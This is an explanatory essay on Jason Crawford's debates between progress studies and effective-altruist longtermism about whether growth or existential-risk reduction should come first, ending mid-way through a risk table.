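# Jason Crawford on progress studies, effective altruism and existential risk

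## Crawford, the two movements and the debate between them

Jason Crawford writes about the history and philosophy of technology and founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that aims to build what he calls a culture of progress. Freethink's short profile *Jason Crawford* says he worked for 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder, and started writing about progress in 2017. He is a leading voice in progress studies, a movement that looks for the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress to speed it up.

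Since 2020 Crawford has been arguing with members of another movement, effective altruism (EA), who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them put preventing human extinction first, while Crawford puts progress first. This disagreement about priorities depends partly on the factual question of whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

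### What the two movements want

Progress studies got its name in 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, published an article calling for a new discipline. In an account excerpted on the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* page, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that the first reaction was mostly negative. People objected that historians already studied progress and business schools already studied innovation. Crawford took up the cause the same year, arguing in *Progress studies as a moral imperative* (2019) that progress is real but not automatic, so people need to understand its causes to protect them.

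What worries the movement most is the Great Stagnation, the claimed slowdown of technological and economic progress since about 1970.

EA has a wider spread of concerns. Some of its members raise money for the cheapest known ways of saving lives in poor countries. Others believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a leading moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risk ("XR" in forum shorthand), meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if most people survived its founding. A global catastrophic risk is less severe, meaning a risk of a worldwide disaster from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic could lead to either outcome, but longtermists weigh the two very differently because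 survivors can rebuild. Crawford's disagreements with EA are mostly with the longtermists.

### Ask me anything, December 2020

On 3 December 2020 Crawford opened a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. At the top of *AMA* ("ask me anything"), Crawford (2020) named his funders: Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme; Open Philanthropy, the biggest EA funder; the Long-Term Future Fund, which backs longtermist projects; and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who gives heavily to work on existential risk. So a good part of his funding came from the effective altruism movement.

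Much of the session was about stagnation. Crawford could find no major breakthrough in manufacturing, agriculture, energy or transport in the past fifty years, and he thought some things, such as the speed of passenger flights, had got worse. He did not list computing and communications, where most people would look first. When a reader brought up cheap renewable energy, he said he would have to read more about it, but that at best it was a revolution still to come, because most energy still came from fossil fuels. He argued that ideas get harder to find within a field as it matures, but that a new field brings a fresh supply of easy ones. After penicillin, for instance, researchers could test many moulds and soil samples against many diseases. On this view, the stagnation came from a failure, decades ago, to open new fields. The trillion-dollar question, he said, was whether new fields are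 themselves getting harder to find, and he did not know the answer.

He was also cautious about remedies because he wanted to understand causes before recommending anything. When pressed for a list, he suggested teaching and celebrating the history of progress, rolling back burdensome regulation, and funding science from more sources than the US federal government and its review committees.

Someone then asked Crawford what EA could learn from progress studies, and his first answer was growth. He thought EA focused on saving lives and relieving suffering, and took less interest in science, technology and general economic growth. He argued that travel, entertainment, beauty and luxury are worth having beyond a life without suffering, and that in the long run general progress has saved more lives than direct charity has. He credited EA with understanding this better than other advocates of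 charity do. The historical claim is strong, but it concerns what progress has achieved in total so far, while effective altruists usually ask where the next dollar would achieve most.

The lack of interest in institutional reform puzzled him more. If you traced most human suffering back far enough, he wrote, you would end up blaming governments and cultures that fail to foster science, invention, industry and business. The best long-term plan for reducing suffering might therefore be to "spread global rationality and capitalism". Later in the thread he narrowed this, saying he had mostly been thinking of the poorest countries, where governments are thoroughly corrupt or cannot keep law and order. He also admitted that he could not yet back all of his laissez-faire leanings with evidence.

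Another reader quoted Collison's comparison of EA to a metal detector that is very good at finding some metals and poor at finding others. Why had it missed progress studies? Crawford thought that people inside EA were better placed to say, but he offered some guesses:

- Effective altruists may rank saving lives above comfort, enjoyment, growth and the advance of knowledge.
- Their taste for data may pull them towards short-term results that they can measure.
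- They may fear existential risk from technology.
- They may see technology, capitalism and growth as less moral or lower in status.
- They may assume that markets already look after these things, so that progress is not neglected and extra effort would add little.

He also suggested a more philosophical explanation, that EA is fundamentally altruistic in its orientation: "Altruism is about giving, whereas progress is about creating." He said he could be wrong and had a lot of reading to do before speculating further.

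Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave this reading in a comment in the same thread that shaped much of what followed. Todd thought Crawford's picture of EA was out of date, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had put more than $100 million into scientific research. He explained that longtermists gave growth less emphasis because they had concluded that changing civilisation's course matters far more than speeding it up, and that far fewer people work on changing it. That bears out two of Crawford's guesses, the fear of existential risk and the belief that growth is not neglected. But longtermists had argued for these conclusions, so "missing" progress studies is not quite the right description. Todd had never seen a proponent of growth or progress studies answer the argument clearly, so he asked, "why should a longtermist EA work on boosting economic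 growth?"

The question was friendly, since Todd expected progress studies to do a great deal of good by ordinary standards and was happy for a few more effective altruists to work on it. Crawford promised a reply, which grew into an essay. Feedback on the draft persuaded him that he needed to rethink it, other deadlines took over, and he shelved it.

### The car and the four questions, June 2021

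Crawford returned to the subject about five months later, after a nudge. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had recently posted his own comparison of the two movements, which he called somewhat cartoonish. Daniel wrote that they mostly agree about the past, since both regard the Industrial Revolution as an enormous gain for human well-being that most people undervalue. But he thought effective altruists would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb, which first gave humanity the means to destroy itself, to a list of the most consequential developments in history.

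The two sides worry about different dangers. Progress advocates fear that science is slowing and that growth may soon end. Longtermists agree that permanent stagnation would be an existential disaster, but they worry more about misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, and they tend to expect progress to speed up anyway, largely because of AI. They therefore want "differential progress", meaning more and earlier changes that protect people and fewer that endanger them. Longtermists typically complain that progress advocates are too indiscriminately optimistic. Progress advocates typically reply that the risks longtermists imagine are either unreal or impossible to reduce except by encouraging innovation in general. Even so, Daniel thought the two sides were probably closer to each other than either was to any other popular worldview.

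Daniel said he did not know the progress community well and asked for corrections. Crawford, writing as someone who knew it well, called the summary a good characterisation, which makes the summary more credible. Daniel also warned that he might be leaving out differences in ethics. He did leave out an important one, since Crawford soon named his own rejection of altruism as perhaps his biggest difference with EA.

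Crawford (2021) then put his questions to the forum in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*. A crux is a point in a disagreement where changing your mind would also change your conclusion. He asked readers to picture all of humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides think the trip is good, and that faster would be better as long as the car doesn't crash. People worried about existential risk think the car is out of control. They want a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates, and might even slow down until they have it. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing down and want to get it back up to speed. They accept that it probably also needs better steering, but put that second.

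His four questions were all addressed to the existential-risk side:

1. How does it weigh costs and benefits? Is any cost too high for any reduction in existential risk, however small? Crawford had the impression that some people would accept a much greater global catastrophic risk in exchange. He suspected a Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs any ordinary cost.
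2. Does it treat technological progress as good by default, with specific dangers to watch for, or as bad until someone shows that it is safe?
3. What would moral and social progress look like in practice, if that has to come before more technology?
4. What does it make of the many people who do not value progress, or who actively oppose it?

The last question is about the other passengers in the car. Some are yelling at the driver to slow down or turn around, and a few are trying to grab the wheel or sabotage the engine. Crawford feared that they would run the car off the road before the two friendly factions had finished their debate, and he had never heard anyone in EA discuss these passengers.

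He added a note that he meant these as things he was unclear about, not as the cruxes themselves. In the replies he sorted the attitudes that someone in EA might take towards progress studies into three: that it is good and worth funding, harmless but unimportant, or actively dangerous. He had been assuming that many held the third view, but from the answers the second seemed more common. He said his own attitude to work on existential risk lay somewhere between the first and the second. If most people on both sides were in that range, the dispute would be about relative priority and neglectedness, though Crawford did not think that was all of it.

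### The *Asterisk* exchange and after

Crawford launched his nonprofit two months after that post, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible* (2021) reported. He next compared the two movements at length in June 2024, by which time he was speaking for an organised community. The comparison was an email exchange with Clara Collier, the editor in chief of *Asterisk* magazine, published as Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024). Collier described herself as an altruist and more or less a utilitarian, though not a longtermist.

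Crawford opened with a history of the two movements. As he understood it, EA began with the philosopher Peter Singer's conclusion that a true altruist would give almost everything to the desperately poor. Californian technologists and economists then drew up spreadsheets of lives saved per dollar. Other philosophers extended the concern to people in the far future, and someone noticed that extinction would prevent all of those people from existing. Crawford called this a top-down path to a cause. He thought the progress community had formed from the bottom up, as people separately came to believe that progress was important, some from reading history, some from a wish to defend Enlightenment values, and some from alarm at the slowdown.

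Collier disputed the sequence. She replied that three groups were working at roughly the same time, between about 2007 and 2009. Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were setting up Giving What We Can at Oxford, which focused only on global poverty. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were steering the charity evaluator GiveWell towards the same cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky was debating Robin Hanson on whether superintelligent AI would drive humanity extinct. The groups later worked together and influenced one another, but they have never fully merged.

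The dates matter because, if Crawford's version were right, worry about AI would be the last step in a chain of ever more abstract reasoning, and a reader who distrusts such chains could dismiss it on that ground. In Collier's version, the worry was there from the start and has to be judged on its own evidence. She argued that effective altruists are united by the belief that people can quantify doing good and should not commit to a cause in advance. She thought many progress advocates share that belief, since Crawford himself argues for progress on the ground that nothing else has done as much for human well-being.

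Crawford answered that most movements, including his own, are probably clusters of people who choose to get along. His includes libertarians, left-leaning "supply-side progressives" and right-leaning champions of American dynamism, along with campaigners for more housing and reformers of research funding. He did not return to his chronology. Under a forum post by Birnbaum (2024), *Progress Studies Vs EA*, a commenter called JWS complained that Crawford had never acknowledged the correction and was attacking "an enemy of his own making". The first charge is a little unfair, because Crawford granted Collier's general point. JWS's argument about money was better. Crawford had contrasted EA's spreadsheets with the progress community's habit of backing brilliant people with crazy ideas, and JWS observed that EA funders seemed to have done the same when they backed Crawford.

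Crawford had already made some of the points he put to Collier. He had argued in 2020, in different words, that EA concentrates on "negating negatives", and in his June 2021 post he had complained that it pays too little attention to public hostility towards technology. A month after the conversation, which he called a good one, he picked out a newer contrast as a key quote in *On “techno-humanism”* (2024), that effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable while progress advocates see it as fragile. Crawford and Collier also disagreed about regulating AI, but they ended on fairly friendly terms. Collier said the fear that comes with rapid change was no argument against progress, or even for slowing it down, and Crawford said he too wanted to reduce the risk of rare disasters.

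Crawford's institute has grown a good deal since then. His *2025 in review* (2025) reports that it had trained 74 writing fellows by the end of that year, and that speakers at its second annual conference included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2025 he also finished *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a series of 21 essays arguing that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, not in themselves. MIT Press is to publish a revised version as a book, which a bookseller now lists under a new title, *The Progress Manifesto* (2027), due on 4 May 2027. The sales copy calls those who warn of human extinction "doomers" and mentions them alongside people who accuse technology of ruining the planet. This is blunter than anything Crawford wrote to Collier.

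Crawford has continued to talk with people who disagree with him. In November 2025 he took part in a Harvard event on the competing worldviews around AI, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Jason Crawford* page lists as "A Dialogue Across Differences". The Roots of Progress Institute scheduled its third conference for 8–11 October 2026 at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that Arun Rao, who attended in 2025, described as run by effective altruists and rationalists. It devoted one of the three tracks to security and resilience, with talks planned on pandemic preparedness, biosecurity and AI safety.

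## Whether growth or preventing extinction should come first

Todd's question, why a longtermist should work on economic growth, rests on an argument with three parts. The future could be enormously long, so losing it would be far worse than reaching it late. Hardly anyone works on preventing that loss, while many governments and companies already work on growth. Faster growth only brings forward a level of wealth that humanity would reach anyway. Someone who accepts these three claims should put the next dollar into preventing extinction. Crawford disputes the argument at several points and rejects the ethics it is based on.

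### Ten thousand years for a thousandth of a point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the claim about the size of the future in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, should care much more about whether people ever settle the galaxy than about when. Each year's delay would mean that an immense number of happy lives are never lived, which seems to be a reason to advance technology as fast as possible. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of arrival by only years or decades. A commenter on *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* quoted Bostrom's conclusion that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

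A simple calculation gives roughly that figure. Suppose the good part of the future lasts a billion equally valuable years. A delay of 10 million years would then remove 1% of the total value, which is as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add.

Crawford pointed out that, by the same logic, cutting the risk by 0.001% would be worth a delay of 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed. This was the kind of Pascal's mugging he had been worried about. He also thought that if faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, then failing to speed up should itself count as a global catastrophe, or close to one. A commenter replied that longtermists use the term more narrowly. Mass poverty was normal before industrialisation and did not threaten civilisation, the commenter argued, so another century of it would be an outrage but probably not a global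 catastrophic risk. The commenter is right about the term, but Crawford was objecting to a way of comparing outcomes that gives a century of poverty almost no weight.

One commenter accepted the 10,000-year trade "in the abstract" but objected on practical grounds. The commenter said that nobody can tell what a 0.001% reduction looks like, and that anyone asking for a billion dollars to pursue a clever strategy could probably persuade them it had at least that chance of working. If any decent pitch meets that threshold, the arithmetic cannot help a funder choose between pitches. Another commenter refused to delay technology by 10 million years for a 0.001% reduction, because everyone now alive would die without its benefits. Bostrom's calculation would not justify that trade either, because the delay is a thousand times too long. The same commenter made a better point, that Bostrom does not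 rely entirely on total utilitarianism. In his later book *Superintelligence*, he would reserve one galaxy's worth of resources, out of millions, for existing people, even if posthumans could get more well-being out of it.

The most common answer was that achievable reductions are not tiny. One commenter guessed, "off the top of my head", that the AI safety community as a whole could remove about 3 percentage points of existential risk. Crawford said he was asking about method, not about how effective the work was. He also pointed out that the relevant number is the difference a particular programme makes, not the size of the risk. If a thousand people together removed those 3 points, each would remove 0.003 points on average, not far above Crawford's 0.001.

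But most worthwhile efforts look tiny if you divide them up like this. A commenter gave the example of a referendum on science funding and innovation-friendly regulation, where one more donation or staff member would almost certainly not change the result, though the whole campaign might well. Someone else applied the point to progress studies, arguing that if one person's work raised the growth rate of the world economy by 0.0000001%, it would be worth billions of dollars a year over centuries. The arithmetic is correct. A $90 trillion economy growing at 2% is about 380 times larger after 300 years, and the extra growth would by then add roughly $10 billion a year. Anyone who defends growth by its compounding effects is also multiplying a very small number by a very large one.

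There is no agreed probability below which a reasonable long shot becomes a Pascal's mugging. *The Crux*, part of a series that Nick Whitaker (2021) wrote from the progress side in answer to Crawford, reports that Tyler Cowen has called betting on futures with less than a 2% chance Pascalian. Whitaker observed that 2% is about an applicant's chance of getting into the startup programme Y Combinator. Crawford's objection works against a longtermist who would accept any sacrifice for any reduction in existential risk, but few people in the thread held that view. One of the keener participants thought an existential catastrophe at least a thousand times as bad as one that humanity was certain to survive, which is a large but finite ratio.

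### Where the next dollar goes

In Crawford's 2020 question session, Todd based his argument from neglectedness on funding. He put spending on AI safety and on reducing catastrophic biological risks at well under $100 million a year each, and spending on research and development worldwide at more than $1 trillion, over 5,000 times the two combined. Todd argued that the value of extra work on a problem is proportional to the problem's importance and neglectedness, so work on humanity's long-term course could be several orders of magnitude more effective than work on growth. He also thought there were stronger theoretical reasons to expect markets to fail at protecting the long-term future than at producing growth. An inventor can sell an invention and keep some of the benefit, but people who do not exist yet cannot pay anyone to protect them.

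Crawford was glad that people worked on existential risk, but could not see it as "literally the only thing worth spending any marginal resources on". A commenter answered with two imaginary investments, one returning 200 per dollar and the other 50, and argued that all the money should go to the better one until its opportunities run out. That happens quickly for a whole civilisation, but may take years for a small movement. The commenter would spend all of a budget of millions on reducing existential risk, but not all of a budget of trillions, and did not know where in between to stop. Another commenter cited a rough target from the philosopher Toby Ord of 0.1% of world output, or about what people spend on ice cream. In 2021 that was around a thousand times the existing budget. The case for giving everything to existential risk therefore weakens as funding grows, and a funder who relies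 on it needs up-to-date figures.

A better reply to Todd starts from a point he accepted, that progress studies is far more neglected than growth in general. The trillion dollars pays for research, while progress studies is a small effort to learn how research and invention could work better. If it made all that spending 0.1% more productive, the world would gain the equivalent of another billion dollars of research every year. It is unclear whether it can. A commenter also suspected that plenty of people outside the movement were already working on similar reforms, which would make it less neglected than it looks. Personal fit also matters. One of the commenters who favoured existential risk thought that someone with an exceptional talent for progress studies might be 10 to 100 times more effective there, enough to outweigh the average difference between the causes.

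### Two per cent or three

Crawford did not understand why longtermists treated faster growth as a gain of a certain number of years. He said the growth rate is what counts. Max Daniel (2021) answered in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* that the importance of the growth rate depends on how long civilisation lasts. Suppose it has 500 years left. At 2% annual growth, the economy doubles every 35 years, or about 14 times. At 3%, it doubles about every 23 years, or 21 times. The seven extra doublings make people about 128 times richer than they would be at 2%. Daniel rounded this to 100 and compared it to the difference between the world of 1900 and today's. Over that horizon, Crawford is right that the growth rate matters enormously.

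But no such rate can last for a billion years. Daniel quoted a calculation that 10,000 years of growth at about the current pace would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy equal to that of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Even at 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, still more than the number of atoms. By a second calculation, if demand for power kept growing as it does now, after 400 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth, after 1,350 the Sun's entire output, and after 2,450 the output of every star in the Milky Way. Settling space would only postpone the limit, because even at the speed of light the volume within reach grows with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually exceeds that.

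If economic growth has a ceiling, a higher growth rate only changes how soon humanity reaches it. Suppose the ceiling is an economy 10²⁰ times the size of today's. Humanity would reach it in about 2,300 years at 2% annual growth and about 1,600 at 3%. Seven centuries is a long time for the people living through them, but it is less than a millionth of a billion years. In Bostrom's terms, cutting existential risk by 0.0001 of a percentage point would be worth more than reaching the ceiling seven centuries sooner.

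Crawford called this a good argument from physics. He had already said in 2020 that progress probably has a theoretical end, though one so "unimaginably far away" that people should treat it as potentially infinite. But he did not trust anyone's ability to extrapolate over so many orders of magnitude. People might expand to other galaxies, or find value in new arrangements of matter instead of more matter. He asked whether longtermists who refuse on moral grounds to discount the far future shouldn't at some point apply an "epistemic discount", because they know so little about it.

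Daniel agreed that some scepticism was in order, but he drew the opposite conclusion. The chance of being so wrong about fundamental physics seemed to him so small that acting on it would be close to a Pascal's mugging. And if he were that wrong, he would probably be wrong about much else too, and would have no particular reason to choose growth. This is a good answer to the hope of endless growth, but it does less to defend the longtermist's own count of future lives, because anyone who cannot foresee the next million years cannot count the lives in them either. If Crawford's discount is applied consistently, most of the value that remains is in the next few centuries, in which 3% growth does beat 2% a hundredfold.

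Cowen defends growth on roughly that horizon, since he expects advanced civilisation to last another 600 or 700 years. *The Crux* makes a similar calculation. An annual extinction risk of 0.1% leaves about a 90% chance of surviving the next century and a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years. If nobody can lower that risk, growth has time to compound, but there is little chance of a galactic future to protect. Whitaker doubted that many progress advocates would be comfortable with this, and Crawford isn't. He wants civilisation to last for millions or billions of years, so he cannot use Cowen's reason for putting growth first.

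One commenter on Crawford's post thought his car metaphor hid the difference between progress advocates and longtermists. In the commenter's version, progress advocates picture a road trip. The holiday is short, its purpose is to see the sights along the way, and a driver who is too careful sees nothing. Longtermists picture a family making a one-way move from an unpleasant homeland to somewhere wonderful, where they may settle for good. Arriving late would hardly matter, but crashing would, and so would stopping in a second-rate town and convincing themselves it was the place they were looking for. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky similarly contrasts rowing a ship faster towards its current destination with steering it to a better one.

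### Crawford's ethics and his distrust of numbers

Crawford has a moral reason to put more weight on the next century than on the billion years after it. In the thread under Daniel's post, he wrote that he was more interested in actual lives than in potential ones. He gave future happy lives some value, but he disliked the idea that people today should suffer for people who do not exist yet. He called this an unresolved paradox in his own mind.

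Philosophers call a similar position a person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist anyway, not how many people come to exist. Bostrom discussed a utilitarian version at the end of his 2003 paper, and Crawford thought his own sympathy for it might explain why he leaned towards speed. He added that his view might change if people already had indefinite lifespans. Presumably this is because someone with forty years left loses a great deal if cures arrive fifty years late, while someone who expects to live for ten thousand years can wait for them and has far more to lose in a catastrophe.

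By 2024, in his exchange with Collier, Crawford was describing himself as neither an altruist nor a utilitarian. He favours what he calls a decentralised morality, in which each person has their own measure of good and there is no universal one to maximise. He thinks these measures are not arbitrary, because people share a biological nature and therefore values such as life, health and happiness, which lead to cooperation and trade. He calls this view enlightened egoism, and it led him to reject the lesson of Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment. He said you would be "kind of a monster" to let a child drown in front of you, but not to refuse an equivalent sacrifice for the global poor. He wants progress because he wants to live in a world that has it, and wants the same for everyone he cares about, "now or in the future".

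That last phrase includes some future people again but doesn't specify how much they count. Writing on the forum as jasoncrawford, he has objected to calling any outcome "preferable" without saying to whom. Asked about a hypothetical case in which the United States could deploy an AI that would prevent almost all further progress, he called the scenario implausible. If it did arise, he said, it would be "a very tough call", and he would weigh the value of progress against the value of survival instead of adding up people and happiness. He did not say how to weigh them, whereas a utilitarian can at least state an exchange rate, however strange, that others can dispute.

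Crawford also distrusts calculations like multiplying a one-in-a-million chance by 10¹⁵ future people to get a result worth a billion lives. He told Collier that progress advocates are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, in which people know too little to assign probabilities, and to refuse to give a p(doom), an estimate of the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Collier conceded more on this point than a longtermist might have. She often argues against relying too heavily on models, and she thinks p(doom) lumps very different outcomes together and can give a false sense of rigour. But she also thinks her instincts are often wrong, sometimes extremely wrong, and that building a model makes her check them against facts even when she discards the answer. She rejected the claim that the risk from AI is unknowable. Most of the arguments for it, she said, start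 from existing technologies and project years or decades ahead. Knightian uncertainty would mean having no idea whether the world was heading for a technological explosion or a few more centuries of business as usual, and she did not believe anyone was that ignorant. Someone could still argue that the case for doom is weak, but that is a claim about the facts. Her argument is the stronger one, because people who decline to name a probability still have to decide what to do, and a donor who gives everything to growth is acting as if the risk were low or impossible to reduce.

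### If only people alive today count

Even if Crawford is right to give little weight to people who do not exist yet, growth does not automatically come first. Daniel thought existential risk this century was so high, and people's ability to reduce it good enough, that he might well give it priority even if he cared mainly about the near future. For example, with 8 billion people alive, a programme that lowered the chance of everyone dying this century by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average, without counting anyone unborn. A commenter in Crawford's thread similarly thought that, per unit of effort, work on AI and biological risks did more for people now alive than the progress agenda did, though the commenter would not support huge sacrifices by the current generation for tiny reductions in risk.

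Growth can also save many lives by the same measure. About 60 million people die each year. If faster progress made treatments that would prevent a tenth of those deaths available one year earlier, it would save 6 million people. The two totals are similar only because of the figures chosen. For people alive today, which should come first depends on how much a given effort can lower the risk of extinction and how much a similar effort can speed up medicine.

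On a person-affecting view, helping the global poor is a third candidate for top priority, alongside growth and preventing extinction. Collier estimated that about one life is lost for every $3,000 moved away from GiveWell's top charities, so backing progress instead means choosing possible benefits to future people over help for some of the poorest people alive. The commenter who favoured AI and biological risks thought the case for putting progress studies first would be strongest for someone who prioritised the current generation over all later ones, rich countries' citizens over the global poor, and the technology of the next few decades over that of 2121. Crawford might accept putting the current generation first, but he has never argued for putting rich countries' citizens ahead of the global poor.

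He could refuse to add up lives in this way, since he recognises no universal scale for doing so. That would not show that growth should come first. Extinction would kill an egoist and everyone the egoist cares about, and one person's work barely changes either the risk of extinction or the growth rate. The far future also matters to someone who cares only about existing people. In the discussion with Daniel, Lukas Gloor pointed out that many people alive now have children, hope for grandchildren or want humanity to continue. Someone who wants to help them achieve their life goals therefore has reason to prevent extinction, even without believing that a world with more happy people is better.

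### Good, unimportant or harmful

Crawford sorted attitudes towards progress studies into good, unimportant and actively harmful, which mixes whether it does good or harm with how much it matters. A commenter on his post added a case he had missed, that progress studies could be harmful but not important enough to oppose. The commenter said that people who worry about existential risk generally expect efforts to raise growth across the board to have less impact, good or bad, than work aimed at particular dangers. Only a small part of any extra economic activity would go to the most harmful technologies or to efforts to avert disaster. So even those who think progress studies does some harm would mostly rather work on something else.

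Other replies were warmer. One commenter listed what a typical person in the camp Crawford called EA/XR believes: that progress is an immense moral good if you set existential risk aside, that economic progress is somewhat good or at worst neutral once you include it, and that the answer to AI risk is to develop safe AI, not to put everything on hold. Crawford said he was "pretty close to agreeing" with the whole list. Another commenter wrote that faster technological progress was probably good on balance, just not the best use of the next dollar. Several wanted slower progress in particular fields, above all advanced AI. These replies date from 2021, and people who answer a friendly question on a forum are not a representative sample of a movement. Still, most of those who took a position agreed that Crawford's work was good and disagreed with him only about priority. Whitaker, from the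 progress side, sided with them in *The Crux*. He thought someone equally willing to work on growth or safety should choose safety.

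## Whether faster progress raises or lowers existential risk

Whitaker's advice treats growth and safety as competing uses of a person's time. If faster progress also made extinction less likely, longtermists would have a reason to support it even if they didn't share Crawford's ethics. Crawford leans towards thinking that faster progress does lower the risk, but he isn't sure. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* he wrote that he could not tell whether giving up on faster progress would raise or lower existential risk, and that any estimate had "very wide error bars". Todd was also unsure, but guessed that faster progress is good on balance.

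### A buffer against the unforeseen

Crawford's first argument for faster progress is that it prepares society for dangers nobody has thought of yet. In his 2020 question session, he called science, technology, infrastructure and surplus wealth "a massive buffer against almost all kinds of risk". A society with plenty of laboratories, factories and spare money can respond to a new disease it never planned for. Crawford drew on the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a little more knowledge would have saved nearly every civilisation that collapsed.

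He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which research will protect people. The scientists who first studied electromagnetic radiation could not have known that it would lead to long-distance communication and medical imaging. He asked where humanity would have been against covid if it had paused in 2010 instead of pursuing mRNA vaccines. People also tend to fear the wrong things. When X-rays were new, people panicked about men seeing through women's clothes, but nobody worried about burns or cancer.

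The vaccine shows that the value of research can be hard to foresee, but covid did not threaten humanity's survival, and one success is weak evidence about the average effect of research. The X-ray story supports caution at least as much as speed, since people missed the harm. Crawford said in the same session that technology is "probably risk-creating by default" when its makers want anything other than safety, such as more power or efficiency.

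The buffer argument is most convincing for natural dangers such as asteroids, which rich societies can afford to watch for. But natural dangers are a very small part of total existential risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that nature's chance of wiping out humanity is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. For someone who puts total existential risk this century at several per cent, even perfect protection against nature would remove little of it, so the buffer has to work against dangers that people create.

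### The Long Reflection

Crawford's vaccine example came from an answer about the Long Reflection, Toby Ord's proposal that humanity should take time to work out its values before making irreversible choices about its future. Crawford said he had not read Ord's account. Going by the questioner's description, he took it to mean a pause in material progress while people improved their morals and reasoning. He objected that a pause would do terrible harm, because lives would go unsaved and people would remain in poverty. It would also require people to know which activities were risky and which were safe, and he did not think anyone could predict that well enough.

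The questioner replied that the description had been written in a hurry and gave Crawford the wrong impression. In Ord's proposal, humanity begins the Long Reflection only after it reaches "existential security", when the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is very low. The questioner thought reaching that point would probably take a fair amount of further technology, including protection against the worst engineered diseases. Ord's proposal would therefore not have stopped vaccine research in 2010. Crawford's objection does apply to anyone who wants to halt all research now, but hardly anyone who answered him wanted that.

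### If progress stopped

Crawford also argues that progress is fragile and that public hostility could end it. Longtermists agree that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, so the two sides differ here about how likely it is.

Most commenters who discussed this thought permanent stagnation unlikely. One took the possibility of stagnation lasting centuries seriously, because population growth has driven past progress and is now slowing. The commenter still thought it much less likely than other existential risks, since even without advanced AI, existing technology would leave room for populations to grow and for poorer countries to catch up with the richest. Another commenter had answered every question correctly in the quiz on human progress that opens Hans Rosling's book *Factfulness*, and expected that friends in EA would too. This commenter suggested that progress advocates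 were perhaps reacting to an ignorant and hostile public that longtermists seldom meet. That may explain why Crawford worries more about stagnation, but it doesn't show whether his worry is justified.

The commenter who took long stagnation seriously added that it would be more dangerous in a world with advanced weapons of mass destruction. This point supports Crawford more than the prospect of progress ending for good does, because even a temporary stagnation could do harm. It would prolong the time the world spends with nuclear weapons and no reliable protection from them, during which a war could start.

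### Dangers that come before their remedies

Nuclear weapons are also the main example on the other side. One commenter pointed out that they were still a profound worry more than 70 years after their invention, with no solution in sight. The world became far richer and more knowledgeable in that time, so general progress can take a very long time to deal with a particular danger. The commenter compared general support for progress to "buying the index". An index fund investor owns a share of every company, good or bad, and faster growth brings forward both vaccines and weapons. If some technologies could be ruinous, the commenter would want humanity to choose among them more carefully.

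Another commenter replied that progress can do harm when it brings a hazard before its remedy, and thought this applied mainly to some AI research and to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. A third commenter made a similar case for delay in synthetic biology, arguing that no known technology could yet kill most of the world's population with a bioweapon, and that if that ability came later, better defences, law enforcement and genetic sequencing might be ready for it.

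But speeding everything up equally doesn't change the order in which technologies arrive. If a dangerous technique arrives ten years before its remedy, doubling the pace of all progress cuts the gap to five years. The objection holds only if some kinds of protection don't speed up with the rest. This is plausible for treaties, laws and careful habits, which depend on people reaching agreement.

People could also invent the wrong mix of things at any speed. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, extends Todd's point about market failure in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh expects markets to produce too much dangerous capability and too little defence, partly because a firm's safeguards also benefit its rivals. That is a good reason to change what people invent, but it does not show that they should invent more slowly.

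One commenter on Crawford's post built a toy simulation of this question. It assumed that the value of good projects rises with the cube of their quality, while the damage from bad ones rises with the seventh power, because destroying the world may be easier than improving it. The expected result was slightly negative when the average project was 0.6 standard deviations better than neutral, and slightly positive at 0.7. Nobody can measure the quality of the world's projects that precisely, so a general feeling that technology is mostly good or mostly dangerous is not enough to answer the question.

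### Risk per year and risk per invention

Faster progress affects state risk and transition risk differently. State risk comes from living with dangerous technology and accumulates with every year people do so. Faster progress reduces this risk if it gets people out of the dangerous period sooner. Transition risk comes from introducing something new and accumulates with every invention. Faster progress leaves it unchanged if each invention is as safe as it would have been at a slower pace, and increases it if haste makes people careless.

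Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous period carries a 0.2% risk of extinction each year and ends once people have made ten inventions, which takes 100 years. Each invention adds a 1% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving the 100 years is about 82% and the chance of surviving the ten inventions is about 90%, so the chance of surviving both is about 74%.

| Pace of progress | Length of the period | Risk from each invention | Total risk |
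|---|---|---|---|
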